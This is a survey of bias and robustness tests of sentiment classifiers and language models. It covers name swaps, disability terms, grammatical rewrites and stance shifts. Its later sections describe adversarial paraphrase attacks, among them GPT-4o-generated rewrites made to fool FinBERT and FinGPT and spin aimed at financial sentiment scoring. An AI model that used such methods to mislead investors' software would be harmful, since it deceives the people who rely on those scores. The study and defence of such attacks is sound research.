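Scores differed by gender in 167 of the 219 submissions (76%) and by race in 186 (85%). The race differences mostly followed a stereotype, with higher scores for anger, fear and sadness for African American names and higher scores for joy and positive sentiment for European American ones. But the differences were small. In the submissions with a consistent gender difference, the average rise or fall was at most 0.03, though the largest single difference was 0.34.

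On anger, fear, joy and sadness, though not valence, the submissions that passed the test by showing no consistent gender difference had larger average shifts than those that failed. On anger, the scores of the 12 that passed shifted by an average of 0.042 when the female version scored higher and 0.043 when it scored lower. In the submissions that failed, these averages were between 0.010 and 0.019. The t-test detects shifts that mostly go in one direction, so a system can pass with large rises and falls that cancel out, while one that adds only 0.01 to the score of every sentence about a woman fails. The system that passes is fairer on average but less stable. Most of the submissions that passed were also poor at scoring tweets, so their large shifts may just reflect poor models.

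The race comparison also averages out most of the effect of individual names. If names within a group differ at random, averaging 20 of them shrinks those differences by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The spread of race differences on valence never exceeded 0.15 for any submission, but this doesn't show how much a score would change if "Amanda" became "Ebony" in a single sentence.

### Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis

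To measure the effect of individual names, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, took real online comments, replaced a pronoun in each with one name after another, and recorded the scores. Let f(x) be the score of the original comment x and f(xₙ) its score with the name n. They define four measures:

- ScoreSens, for one name, is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments. It keeps its sign, so it shows whether the name raises or lowers scores.
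- ScoreDev is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names, calculated for each comment and then averaged over comments.
- ScoreRange is the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged in the same way.
- LabelDist compares the set A of comments that get a certain label with the pronoun and the set B that get it with the name. It is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over names.

Their opening example puts the names of four singers into the same sentence. On a scale from −1 to 1, their sentiment model scores "I hate Justin Timberlake" at −0.30, "I hate Katy Perry" at −0.10, "I hate Taylor Swift" at −0.40 and "I hate Rihanna" at −0.60. The ScoreRange is −0.10 − (−0.60) = 0.50, a quarter of the scale. The scores differ from their mean of −0.35 by 0.05, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.25, so the ScoreDev is √(0.13 / 4), or about 0.18.

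The other two measures also need the score of the sentence with a pronoun, which the example does not include. Suppose that "I hate him" and "I hate her" both score −0.35. ScoreSens is then +0.05 for Timberlake, +0.25 for Perry, −0.05 for Swift and −0.25 for Rihanna. A different pronoun score would change all four values by the same amount, so Perry and Rihanna would still be 0.50 apart. LabelDist also needs a cutoff. If the model labels everything below −0.20 negative, only the Perry sentence is not labelled negative, and LabelDist is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. With the cutoff at zero, all the sentences are labelled negative and LabelDist is 0, although the scores have not changed.

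In the main experiment, Prabhakaran and colleagues used 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit and a fitness forum. The names belonged to controversial celebrities and politicians. The researchers also tested a model that scores toxicity (how abusive a comment is) from 0 to 1.

| Comments | Sentiment ScoreDev | Sentiment ScoreRange | Toxicity ScoreDev | Toxicity ScoreRange |
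|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, politicians | 0.070 | 0.360 | 0.022 | 0.107 |
| Facebook, public figures | 0.083 | 0.420 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Reddit | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.022 | 0.107 |
| Fitness forum | 0.071 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.103 |

They conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names than the toxicity model. Its deviation is more than three times as large, but its scale is twice as long. As a share of the scale, its deviation is about 1.6 times as large.

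The range of sentiment scores, 18% to 21% of the scale, is the gap between the most and least favorable of many names, and adding names can only widen it. The deviation is closer to the difference an ordinary user would see. If the scores for different names follow a bell curve, two names picked at random would differ by 0.08 or 0.09 on average, less than 5% of the scale. The "I hate" example has a deviation of 0.18, more than twice that of a typical comment.

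LabelDist needs similar care because it is not a flip rate. Prabhakaran and colleagues report it only for toxicity, where it lies between 0.10 and 0.40 depending on the cutoff. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comments count as toxic with the pronoun, and a name removes one from the set and adds another. The two sets share 9 comments out of 11, so LabelDist is 1 − 9/11, or 0.18, but only 2 labels in 1,000 have flipped. For someone who bans people for posting toxic comments, 0.18 is the more useful number, because they care mostly about the few comments labelled toxic.

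### Whether the name should matter

All this assumes that the name should make no difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues themselves point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. They reply that trends across a whole corpus still indicate systematic bias. This is only partly convincing, because averaging over many comments removes random effects but not the effect of a bad reputation, which tends to lower scores wherever it is relevant. Choosing controversial people makes this problem worse. Some of the range of 0.36 to 0.42 may therefore be correct behavior.

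The objection is weaker for "I hate Rihanna", because "hate" already makes the speaker's attitude clear. The sentiment and toxicity models also rank the singers differently. Of the four sentences, the one about Rihanna gets the most negative sentiment score but the lowest toxicity score, 0.69, while the one about Timberlake gets the highest toxicity score, 0.90. No obvious fact about the singers would justify both rankings.

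Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven language models to classify the sentiment towards the person named. They left out sentences that a new name would make false, such as those that mention "US President Donald Trump". They measured inconsistency by the entropy of the labels each sentence received, which is zero if every name gets the same label. If 90% of names got "positive" and 10% got "neutral", the entropy would be 0.47 bits. Using invented people is one way to separate the effect of a name from the effect of the person's reputation.

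All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent, and the models generally gave right-wing and far-right politicians more negative labels. Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with a fictional one of the same gender, birth year and country. Inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The rise in accuracy suggests that the politicians' reputations had misled the models in these sentences. Some inconsistency remained, with slightly more positive labels for female names and more negative ones for Russian and other non-Western names. An invented politician has no reputation, so the Hitler objection can't explain these differences.

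Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, instead wrote sentences whose wording determines the correct answer, whatever name is inserted. In one, X's funding claims "collapsed when partners requested verification", so X should be judged not credible whether X is Sweden or Algeria. They tested 16 open models on politicians, countries and companies, using tasks that included sentiment, and converted each model's label probabilities into a graded score. Among politicians, Donald Trump had the lowest average score, −0.87, and Jacinda Ardern the highest, +0.55.

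These figures are in standard deviations, not points on the score's own scale. For each sentence, the method subtracts the average score across all names from each name's score and divides by the standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 0.01, a result of −0.87 would mean a shift of less than 0.01. The averages are large when a name consistently scores higher or lower than others, even if the shifts are small. So the finding that larger models are more biased (0.105 against 0.076) suggests that they score the same names higher or lower more consistently, but it doesn't show that changing the name shifts their scores more.

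### Disability terms

*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) also used Prabhakaran's measures, applying them to descriptions of people. It compared older tools' scores for sentences such as "I have a deaf friend" with their scores for the same sentences without the description. Common terms such as "blind" and "deaf" lowered the scores of TextBlob, a simple programming library, by 0.21 on average. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "depression" lowered the scores of VADER, which looks words up in a dictionary, by 0.25. VADER was probably reacting to words such as "loss" that are negative in most other contexts.

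Results from the newer tools show why such a test needs a control. Scores from DistilBERT, a small neural network, fell by 0.13 when clinical disability terms were added and by 0.15 for common ones. They also fell by 0.05 for ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big", so about a third of the drop may come from adding any word. Scores from Google's commercial service fell by 0.04 for clinical terms, 0.02 for common ones and 0.05 for the ordinary adjectives, so on these averages disability terms did not lower its scores more than ordinary adjectives did.

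Seyyed-Kalantari and Khattak found that template sentences that name a group outright also distort measurements of bias in language models. Such sentences consistently make the models appear to label text associated with White people as negative disproportionately often. First names signal a group less directly and are closer to the text a classifier processes in ordinary use.

### The corpus on language models

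In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) asked four small language models to rate the intensity of the emotion in the sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus from 1 to 100. The table shows the average for women minus the average for men.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | −3.48 | −0.80 | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Phi-3.5 | +0.06 | +0.53 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
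| Mistral 7B | +1.23 | +1.55 | +1.21 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.95 | +3.33 | +0.88 | +1.75 |

Kumar and colleagues write that all four models gave women slightly higher intensities, but TinyLlama did so only for joy, while the other three did so for every emotion. Most of the gaps are under 2 points, similar to those of 2018. For race, the direction of the gap varied between models. In Llama it also varied between emotions, with anger rated 1.8 points higher for African American names and sadness 3.5 points lower.

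TinyLlama has the largest race gap for anger, at 4.3 points, and almost all of it comes from the word "displeasing". Sentences with that word averaged 80 for European American names and 44 for African American ones. Without them, the gap shrinks to about 0.7. The figure for men with "displeasing" is also unusually high, so a few extreme or misread answers about European American men may have caused both anomalies. The models also sampled their answers at temperature 1, which adds run-to-run variation, and the averages alone don't show how much.

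In a replication, *Exploring Social Bias in Slovenia*, Caporusso, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) adapted the corpus to Slovenian, again with eleven templates and 8,640 sentences, and had three language models rate valence. They found limited evidence of a difference between Slovenian and other names, and no evidence of one between women and men. Human participants in a separate test, however, showed an implicit preference for Slovenian names. Because both the language and the models changed, it is hard to say why the result differs from that of 2018. The result also concerns differences between groups, and the 2018 submissions showed that a model can pass such a test while its scores for individual sentences change considerably.

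*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) ran a similar test on 19 larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The study swapped first names in 211 short biographies and asked the models yes-or-no questions about 39 traits. Eighteen of the 19 called people with Black names aggressive more often than people with White names, but the average gap was only 1.2 percentage points. Sixteen called people with Arab names emotional more often, by 1.9 points on average. Most such gaps were too small to be statistically significant for a single model.

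Törnberg also rewrote short messages from standard American English into African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammatical rules, without changing their content. All 19 models classified the rewritten messages as angry more often, by 15 points on average.

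## Rewriting a sentence in a different grammatical form

Törnberg's dialect rewrites changed the grammar of a message and also gave clues about who wrote it. Isolating the effect of grammar requires rearranging a sentence while keeping its content, main words and apparent author the same. The table shows a restaurant complaint rearranged in this way.

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The waiter ignored us when we asked for the bill. |
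| Passive | We were ignored by the waiter when we asked for the bill. |
| Clauses reordered | When we asked for the bill, the waiter ignored us. |
| Split in two | We asked for the bill. The waiter ignored us. |
| Cleft | It was the waiter who ignored us when we asked for the bill. |

All five versions describe the same waiter ignoring the same customers at the same moment. The passive puts the customers first, and the reordered version ends with the waiter ignoring them. Splitting the sentence removes "when", so the reader has to infer that the waiter was responding to the request. The cleft, which uses "it was" to single out one part of the sentence, suggests that other staff behaved better.

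Any reader would call all five versions negative, so the label should stay the same. A graded score might reasonably shift a little, since the cleft puts more blame on the waiter and the split version may sound milder. We can't know how large a shift is reasonable without asking readers.

Emphasis matters more when a text contains both praise and criticism. "The service was slow, but the food was superb" and "The food was superb, but the service was slow" report the same facts, but the second sounds like a worse review because the main point usually follows "but". In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) advised people labelling film reviews that, where opinions conflict, a word such as "but" helps to show the main sentiment. Swapping the clauses around "but" can therefore justify a large change in a graded score, and perhaps a different label, whereas moving a "when" clause should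 cause neither.

A passive can also omit who acted. "We were ignored when we asked for the bill" no longer mentions the waiter, which matters if a system scores the staff separately from the food.

### The paraphrase generators of 2018 and 2021

Early experiments on grammar used neural networks built to produce paraphrases with a chosen structure. To train one for *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) needed millions of pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different grammar. They used a collection of English sentences with Czech counterparts, in which a program had translated the Czech back into English. Pairing each original English sentence with its back-translation gave over 50 million pairs.

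An automatic parser then built a tree for each sentence, showing how its words group into phrases. In training, the network received the first sentence of a pair and the tree of the second, and had to produce the second sentence. It thus learned to express the content of one sentence in the grammar of another. Few users would want to write out a whole tree, so a user can instead supply a template, which is the top two levels of the tree. The template of "She drove home" is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A second network expands the template into a full tree, which the first network then uses to produce the sentence.

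Iyyer and colleagues attacked an LSTM classifier trained on the Stanford film-review sentences. For each sentence they picked ten templates at random from the twenty most common and generated a paraphrase for each. They threw out paraphrases that shared too few words with the original or that a separate model scored as too different in meaning. A sentence counted as broken if the classifier labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly.

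The attack turned a correct prediction into a wrong one for 41.8% of the sentences. Ten ordinary back-translations per sentence, which mostly replace words and keep the grammar, did so for 20.2%. If the classifier was as accurate on these sentences as on its test set (83.1%), the attack succeeded on about 50% of the sentences that the classifier had originally labeled correctly.

Crowdworkers then labelled 100 of the paraphrases that had fooled the classifier. Their labels matched the original label for 77.1% of the network's paraphrases and 68.1% of the back-translations. Multiplying these percentages by the share of sentences on which each method fooled the classifier suggests that the network's valid paraphrases fooled it on roughly 32% of sentences, more than twice the roughly 14% for back-translation.

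However, a rewritten sentence can keep the same label and still differ in meaning from the original. In a separate check on general text, workers rated 62.3% of the network's outputs as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% as not paraphrases. Ordinary back-translation did about equally well.

In one published example, the network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". This changes little except the word order, yet the classifier got the new version wrong. In another, characters who were "very creatively constructed" became "often built from memory to backstory". That rewrite removes some of the praise as well as changing the structure, so a less positive score would be reasonable. The 41.8% figure includes both kinds of change in unknown proportions.

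Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, trained a paraphrasing system, SynPG, without pairs of paraphrased sentences. SynPG learns to reconstruct a sentence from its syntax tree and an unordered set of its words. It cannot copy the word order, so it has to take the grammar from the tree. To produce a paraphrase, the user gives it the words of a sentence and a different tree.

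This design has a weakness, since word order carries meaning. For example, the unordered words of "The service was slow, but the food was superb" don't show whether the service or the food was slow. Huang and Chang acknowledge that order matters and rely on the network to learn which combinations are plausible. Human raters judged 44.3% of SynPG's outputs to be grammatical paraphrases, 32.0% ungrammatical paraphrases and 23.7% not paraphrases.

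Huang and Chang also used SynPG to make a sentiment classifier more stable. They added four paraphrases of each training sentence to the training data, then attacked the classifier with five paraphrases of each test sentence, generated by Iyyer and colleagues' network.

| Training data | Accuracy on SST-2 | Sentences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 91.9% | 46.7% |
| Original sentences and SynPG paraphrases | 88.9% | 39.6% |

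The extra training reduced the share of broken sentences by 7.1 points but raised the error rate on ordinary sentences from 8.1% to 11.1%. The share of sentences that the classifier labelled correctly in every version rose by four or five points, depending on whether the broken share is measured against all sentences or only those the classifier first got right. Someone who expects oddly built sentences might accept that trade, but the classifier would be worse on texts that resemble the original test set.

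Faulty paraphrases probably caused some of the loss. Four out of five training sentences now came from SynPG, and each inherited the label of its original. If about a quarter of them differed in meaning from the original, as in the human ratings, many would have had a doubtful label. Training on paraphrases does not always cause such a loss. When Iyyer and colleagues trained their LSTM on their own paraphrases, the share of broken sentences fell from 41.8% to 31.4% and accuracy barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.0%. But their test was easier, because the attack used the same generator and templates as the training data.

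Both systems are now history. A general language model can put a sentence into the passive on request, and people can check the result.

### Seventeen kinds of edit to film reviews

Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of small edit to sentences from SST-2. They discarded edits that changed more characters than expected, then paid people to check the rest in two stages, with four annotators per sentence. This left about 100 edited sentences for most kinds of edit.

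In the first stage, annotators saw the original, the edited version and a description of the intended edit, and judged whether the edit was correct and the result fluent. Across the study's four classification tasks, 76% of the changes from active to passive passed, compared with 93% of the rewrites in casual English and only 50% of the edits that replaced a simple word with one that had a prefix or suffix. These figures exclude spelling, capitals and punctuation. In the second stage, annotators labelled the edited sentences without knowing the original labels, and Otmakhova and colleagues discarded any sentence labelled "neutral". Annotators gave 53% of the sentences with an added negation a different label from the original.

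The measure compares a model's answers before and after the edit. Let oᵢ be 1 if the model labels original sentence i correctly and 0 if not, and let mᵢ be the same for the edited version. Then

U = (100 / N) · Σᵢ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where N is the number of sentences. A change from wrong to right counts as much as one from right to wrong, so improvements can't cancel out losses. With two labels, and as long as the correct label stays the same, U is simply the flip rate. Where the correct label changes, as in about half of the negated sentences, a model that keeps its old answer adds to U.

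The table gives U in percent for three fine-tuned classifiers (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five prompted language models, with the most disruptive edits first.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a negation | 22.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| Add an evaluative word or phrase | 19.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
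| Change active to passive | 9.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Rewrite in Singlish (Singaporean creole English) | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Use names or objects from another region | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Swap two people or things | 4.5 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Rewrite in casual English | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
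| Add, change or remove a linking word | 3.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Use a synonym, related word, nonsense word or idiom | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Use a word with a prefix or suffix | 3.4 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Use a compound word | 3.2 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Use an old-fashioned word | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
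| Shorten or lengthen the text | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Change capital letters | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Misspell a word | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Add a word with "and" or "or" | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Change punctuation | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
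| Average | 6.5 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Putting a sentence into the passive changed more answers than misspelling a word, even though the passive is correct English. The change to the passive is also the only purely grammatical edit in the table, because swapping two people or things changes who did what, and adding a word with "and" adds content.

With about 100 sentences per edit, each percentage point is roughly one sentence, and the 95% confidence interval for a result of 4% runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. Most differences between two models on one edit could therefore be due to chance. Averages are a little more reliable. On the passive edit, the fine-tuned classifiers average 9.3% and the language models 5.2%, or 4.0% without Claude 3.5. Over all the edits, the fine-tuned classifiers average 6.5% and the language models 5.0%.

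Claude 3.5 is the exception, with the highest average of all eight. GPT-5 has the lowest. However, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at temperature 1, while the other language models ran at 0, so some of the changed answers from those two may be run-to-run variation. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. Otmakhova and colleagues also told GPT-5 which kind of edit had been made to a sentence, but its average U for sentiment hardly changed.

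The two edits at the top of the table are the hardest to interpret as instability. Negation often should change the label, and an added evaluation can also reverse a sentence's sentiment, as "coldly" might in a mildly positive sentence. For sentiment, the paper gives a rate of changed labels only for negation. If the re-labelling missed some sentences whose correct label had changed, part of the 14.1% would be correct behavior.

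In Moradi and Samwald's experiment, a random one-letter typing error lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by 14 to 17 percentage points. Here, a misspelled word changed only 4% of BERT's answers, with a confidence interval that ends at 9.8%. When the correct label stays the same, accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers that change, so the two results conflict unless the models or the misspellings differed in some important way. GPT-4o chose which words to misspell and may have avoided the ones that mattered most. Still, the spelling result is another reason to doubt the size of the earlier drops.

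A single change to the passive flipped 9% of BERT's labels, while Huang and Chang's older attack, which counts a sentence as broken if any of five paraphrases flips its label, broke 46.7% of sentences. If five edits each flipped 9% of labels independently, they would break 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%, of sentences. The true figure would be lower because real edits tend to flip the same borderline sentences, but much of the gap could still come from using five attempts instead of one.

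### Evidence from other tasks

The experiments above count labels and use language models from 2024 and 2025. Three newer studies tested grammatical changes on more recent or more varied models, but none of them involved sentiment.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, compared how changes of wording and changes of grammar affect 23 language models. They used MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (questions about a passage of text) and AMEGA (clinical cases that require written answers). Llama 3.3 made both kinds of edit. For wording, it replaced words with synonyms throughout a question. For grammar, a parser identified which of eight changes a sentence allowed, such as active to passive or "gave him the book" to "gave the book to him". The program then picked one at random, and Llama made the change.

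| Task | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores almost everywhere. On MMLU, it significantly reduced the accuracy of every model except the smallest, whose original score of 13.3% left little room for a drop. Changing the grammar had mixed effects. Most models scored slightly lower on MMLU and SQuAD. Five scored slightly higher on AMEGA, but none of those gains was statistically significant. For the two smallest Gemma models, changing the grammar reduced the number of exact answers on SQuAD more than using synonyms did.

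Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on surface wording than on grammatical structure. The comparison is not quite even, because the synonym edits changed words throughout a question, while the grammatical edits made only one change, in the main clause of a sentence. Some synonyms also altered the question. In one example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate.

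The ranking also doesn't clearly carry over to sentiment. In Otmakhova and colleagues' results, rewriting sentences in the passive changed 6.8% of answers on average, while synonyms and other word replacements changed 4.1%. The samples are too small to establish that grammar matters more than word choice for sentiment, but they don't support the opposite view.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tests 23 models on 14 ethical decision scenarios, each written in four grammatical frames. It classifies 45.2% of the model-scenario combinations as highly fragile and 13.0% as robust. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the fragility. But the frames also differ in whether they are worded positively or negatively, so the figures combine sensitivity to grammar with difficulty in handling negation.

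The closest match to a graded sentiment score is a study of political opinions. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small open models how strongly they agreed with 239 policy statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They rewrote each statement in up to six ways. Two of these reversed its meaning, by adding "not" or by using an opposite expression. The other four were meant to preserve it. For the statement that organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate, these were:

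- Passive: the certificate "should be able to be requested by organizers".
- It-cleft: "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers" should be able to request.
- Wh-cleft: "What the organizers" should be able to request "is a vaccination certificate".
- Support verb: organizers should be able to "make a request for" a certificate.

A language model produced these four versions, and the researchers checked them by hand. Not every statement could be changed in all four ways. They found 194 usable passives and over 230 clefts of each type, but only 122 sentences with support verbs.

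Each model answered every version 30 times, so Huang and colleagues could separate the effect of grammar from run-to-run variation. They split the variance of the answers into three parts: variance from repeating the same prompt, from rewriting a statement, and from differences between statements. The table converts their published variances into typical differences in points on the scale by doubling each variance and taking the square root.

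| Model | Same statement twice | Support verb | Passive | Wh-cleft | It-cleft | Two different statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The figures for the rewrites compare averages of 30 answers, so chance explains very little of them. Even for Qwen3 4B, the noisiest model, averaging reduces the noise from 0.49 to about 0.09. The scale is six points long, so a typical shift was between 5% of its length (Qwen3 14B with a support verb) and 20% (Gemma 3 4B with an it-cleft).

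The larger model in each family had smaller shifts, but its scores also differed less from one statement to another. With an it-cleft, the typical shift was 58% of the typical difference between two unrelated statements for the smaller Gemma model and 57% for the larger one, while for Qwen it fell from 69% to 61%. By this measure, size hardly helped with it-clefts. It helped more with passives, where the ratio fell from 52% to 37% for Gemma and from 49% to 39% for Qwen.

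Labels appeared more stable than scores. Huang and colleagues counted a flip only if a model clearly agreed with one version of a statement and clearly disagreed with the other. When they combined an it-cleft with a passive, labels flipped in 15.2% of the eligible pairs for Gemma 3 4B but only 1.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Yet an it-cleft alone typically moved Gemma 3 12B's score by 0.92 points. The flip rate doesn't capture most of this movement, partly because it excludes statements on which the model had no clear opinion. Gemma 3 12B had a clear opinion in only slightly more than half of all cases.

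To find where in a model the shift occurs, the researchers ran the model on the original statement and saved its internal state at the last position of the prompt for each layer. They then ran it on the rewritten statement, replacing the state at one layer with that layer's saved state. Doing this in the middle and later layers largely restored the original distribution of answers. They acknowledge that this does not show where the shift begins. By the later layers, the state at that position contains most of what the model will use to answer, so replacing it would undo a shift from almost any source.

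Some of the shift may be legitimate. The cleft "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request" suggests that organizers should be able to request something and that the only question is what. Someone who opposes all such checks might object to that more strongly than to the plain statement. In all four models, clefts caused the largest shifts, followed by passives and then support verbs. Clefts also change the emphasis most, so emphasis could explain this order, although each form used a somewhat different set of statements. Huang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the different versions, so we can't tell how much of the shift a careful reader would share. But it is hard to see why changing "request" to "make a request for" should typically move an opinion by 0.63 points, as it did in Gemma 3 4B.

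## Paraphrases that mislead financial sentiment models

Huang and colleagues applied the same few rewrites to every policy statement, regardless of how they affected a model's answer. A company reporting its own results can instead look for the wording that scores best, and it has a reason to do so if investors' software will score the report. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, notes that companies already adapt their disclosures to machine readers.

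Sentiment also means something different in finance. The standard test set, Financial PhraseBank, contains 4,845 sentences from financial news. According to *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis in Document* (2021), annotators with a background in finance or business labelled the sentences by their likely effect on the share price. "The company's losses fell by half" is therefore positive, although "losses" and "fell" are negative words.

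### Beating a word list

Leippold used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, to rewrite sentences from PhraseBank so that they would mislead the dictionary method. This method counts the words in a text that appear on lists of positive and negative words. Leippold reports that the rewrites misled the method on nearly 99% of the negative sentences. Only about 12% of PhraseBank is negative, but bad news is what a company would most want to disguise.

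Paraphrases can mislead a sentiment dictionary because its word list is finite, and a fluent writer can nearly always avoid the listed words. Take an invented sentence, "The division reported heavy losses after demand weakened", and the paraphrase "The division spent far more than it earned after customers bought less." A dictionary may list "losses" and "weakened", but neither word appears in the paraphrase.

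The working-paper version of *Sentiment Spin*, from February 2023, states that methods such as BERT, which read words in context, "remain robust", and the published abstract recommends them. But rewrites designed to avoid the words in a sentiment dictionary are a weak test of BERT. The TextFooler experiments showed that edits made to fool one classifier often fail on another, so testing whether a context-aware model is stable requires paraphrases written to fool that model.

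Dictionaries are still used to measure financial sentiment. In 2026 the European Central Bank compared a dictionary, the classifier FinBERT and a prompted GPT model on two decades of its *Financial Stability Review*, and found that their results broadly moved together. This is compatible with Leippold's result, because nobody had rewritten the *Review* to mislead any of the methods.

### Battle of Transformers

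In *Battle of Transformers*, Can Türetken and Leippold (2024) tested that hope directly by attacking two context-aware models, FinBERT and FinGPT. FinBERT is a version of BERT fine-tuned for financial sentiment, and FinGPT is a language model with broader training on financial tasks. They used PhraseBank and two other public datasets, Twitter Financial News Sentiment and SEntFiN, a collection of financial news annotated by company or other entity.

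GPT-4o writes several paraphrases of a sentence, and the attack favours those that are close to the original according to GPT-4o but far from it according to the classifier under attack. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is unchanged. Unlike Iyyer and colleagues' network, which had to follow a chosen syntax tree, GPT-4o can change words and grammar together.

The journal version appeared in 2026. A review of it by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, gives the following shares of changed labels.

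| Dataset | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | low forties |
| SEntFiN | 50% | low forties |

By the same account, FinBERT's accuracy on PhraseBank fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. In *tripping up sentiment indicators*, a second commentator, klementoninvesting, describes a 2025 version of the paper and reports that roughly 40% of FinGPT's labels changed and its accuracy fell by about 20%, averaged over the three datasets.

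The PhraseBank figures are consistent with each other. If 30% of FinBERT's labels changed and its accuracy fell by 26.2 points, nearly all the changes were from right to wrong. The attack success rate is then about 28% for FinBERT and 21% for FinGPT.

The starting accuracy also suggests that Can Türetken and Leippold used the PhraseBank sentences whose annotators all agreed. *FinBERT* (Araci, 2019), the paper that introduced the model, reports 97% accuracy on these unanimous sentences but 86% on the whole set. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) measured 97.17% on the unanimous sentences. If the attack used these sentences, the errors can't be explained by originals that people found hard to label. About 61% of the unanimous sentences are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would get every positive and negative sentence wrong but still score only about ten points below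 the attacked FinBERT's 71.0%.

FinBERT was trained on PhraseBank, which may explain why its labels changed less often there than on the other two datasets. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to its predictions on text that resembles its training data, so fewer of those predictions lie near a decision boundary.

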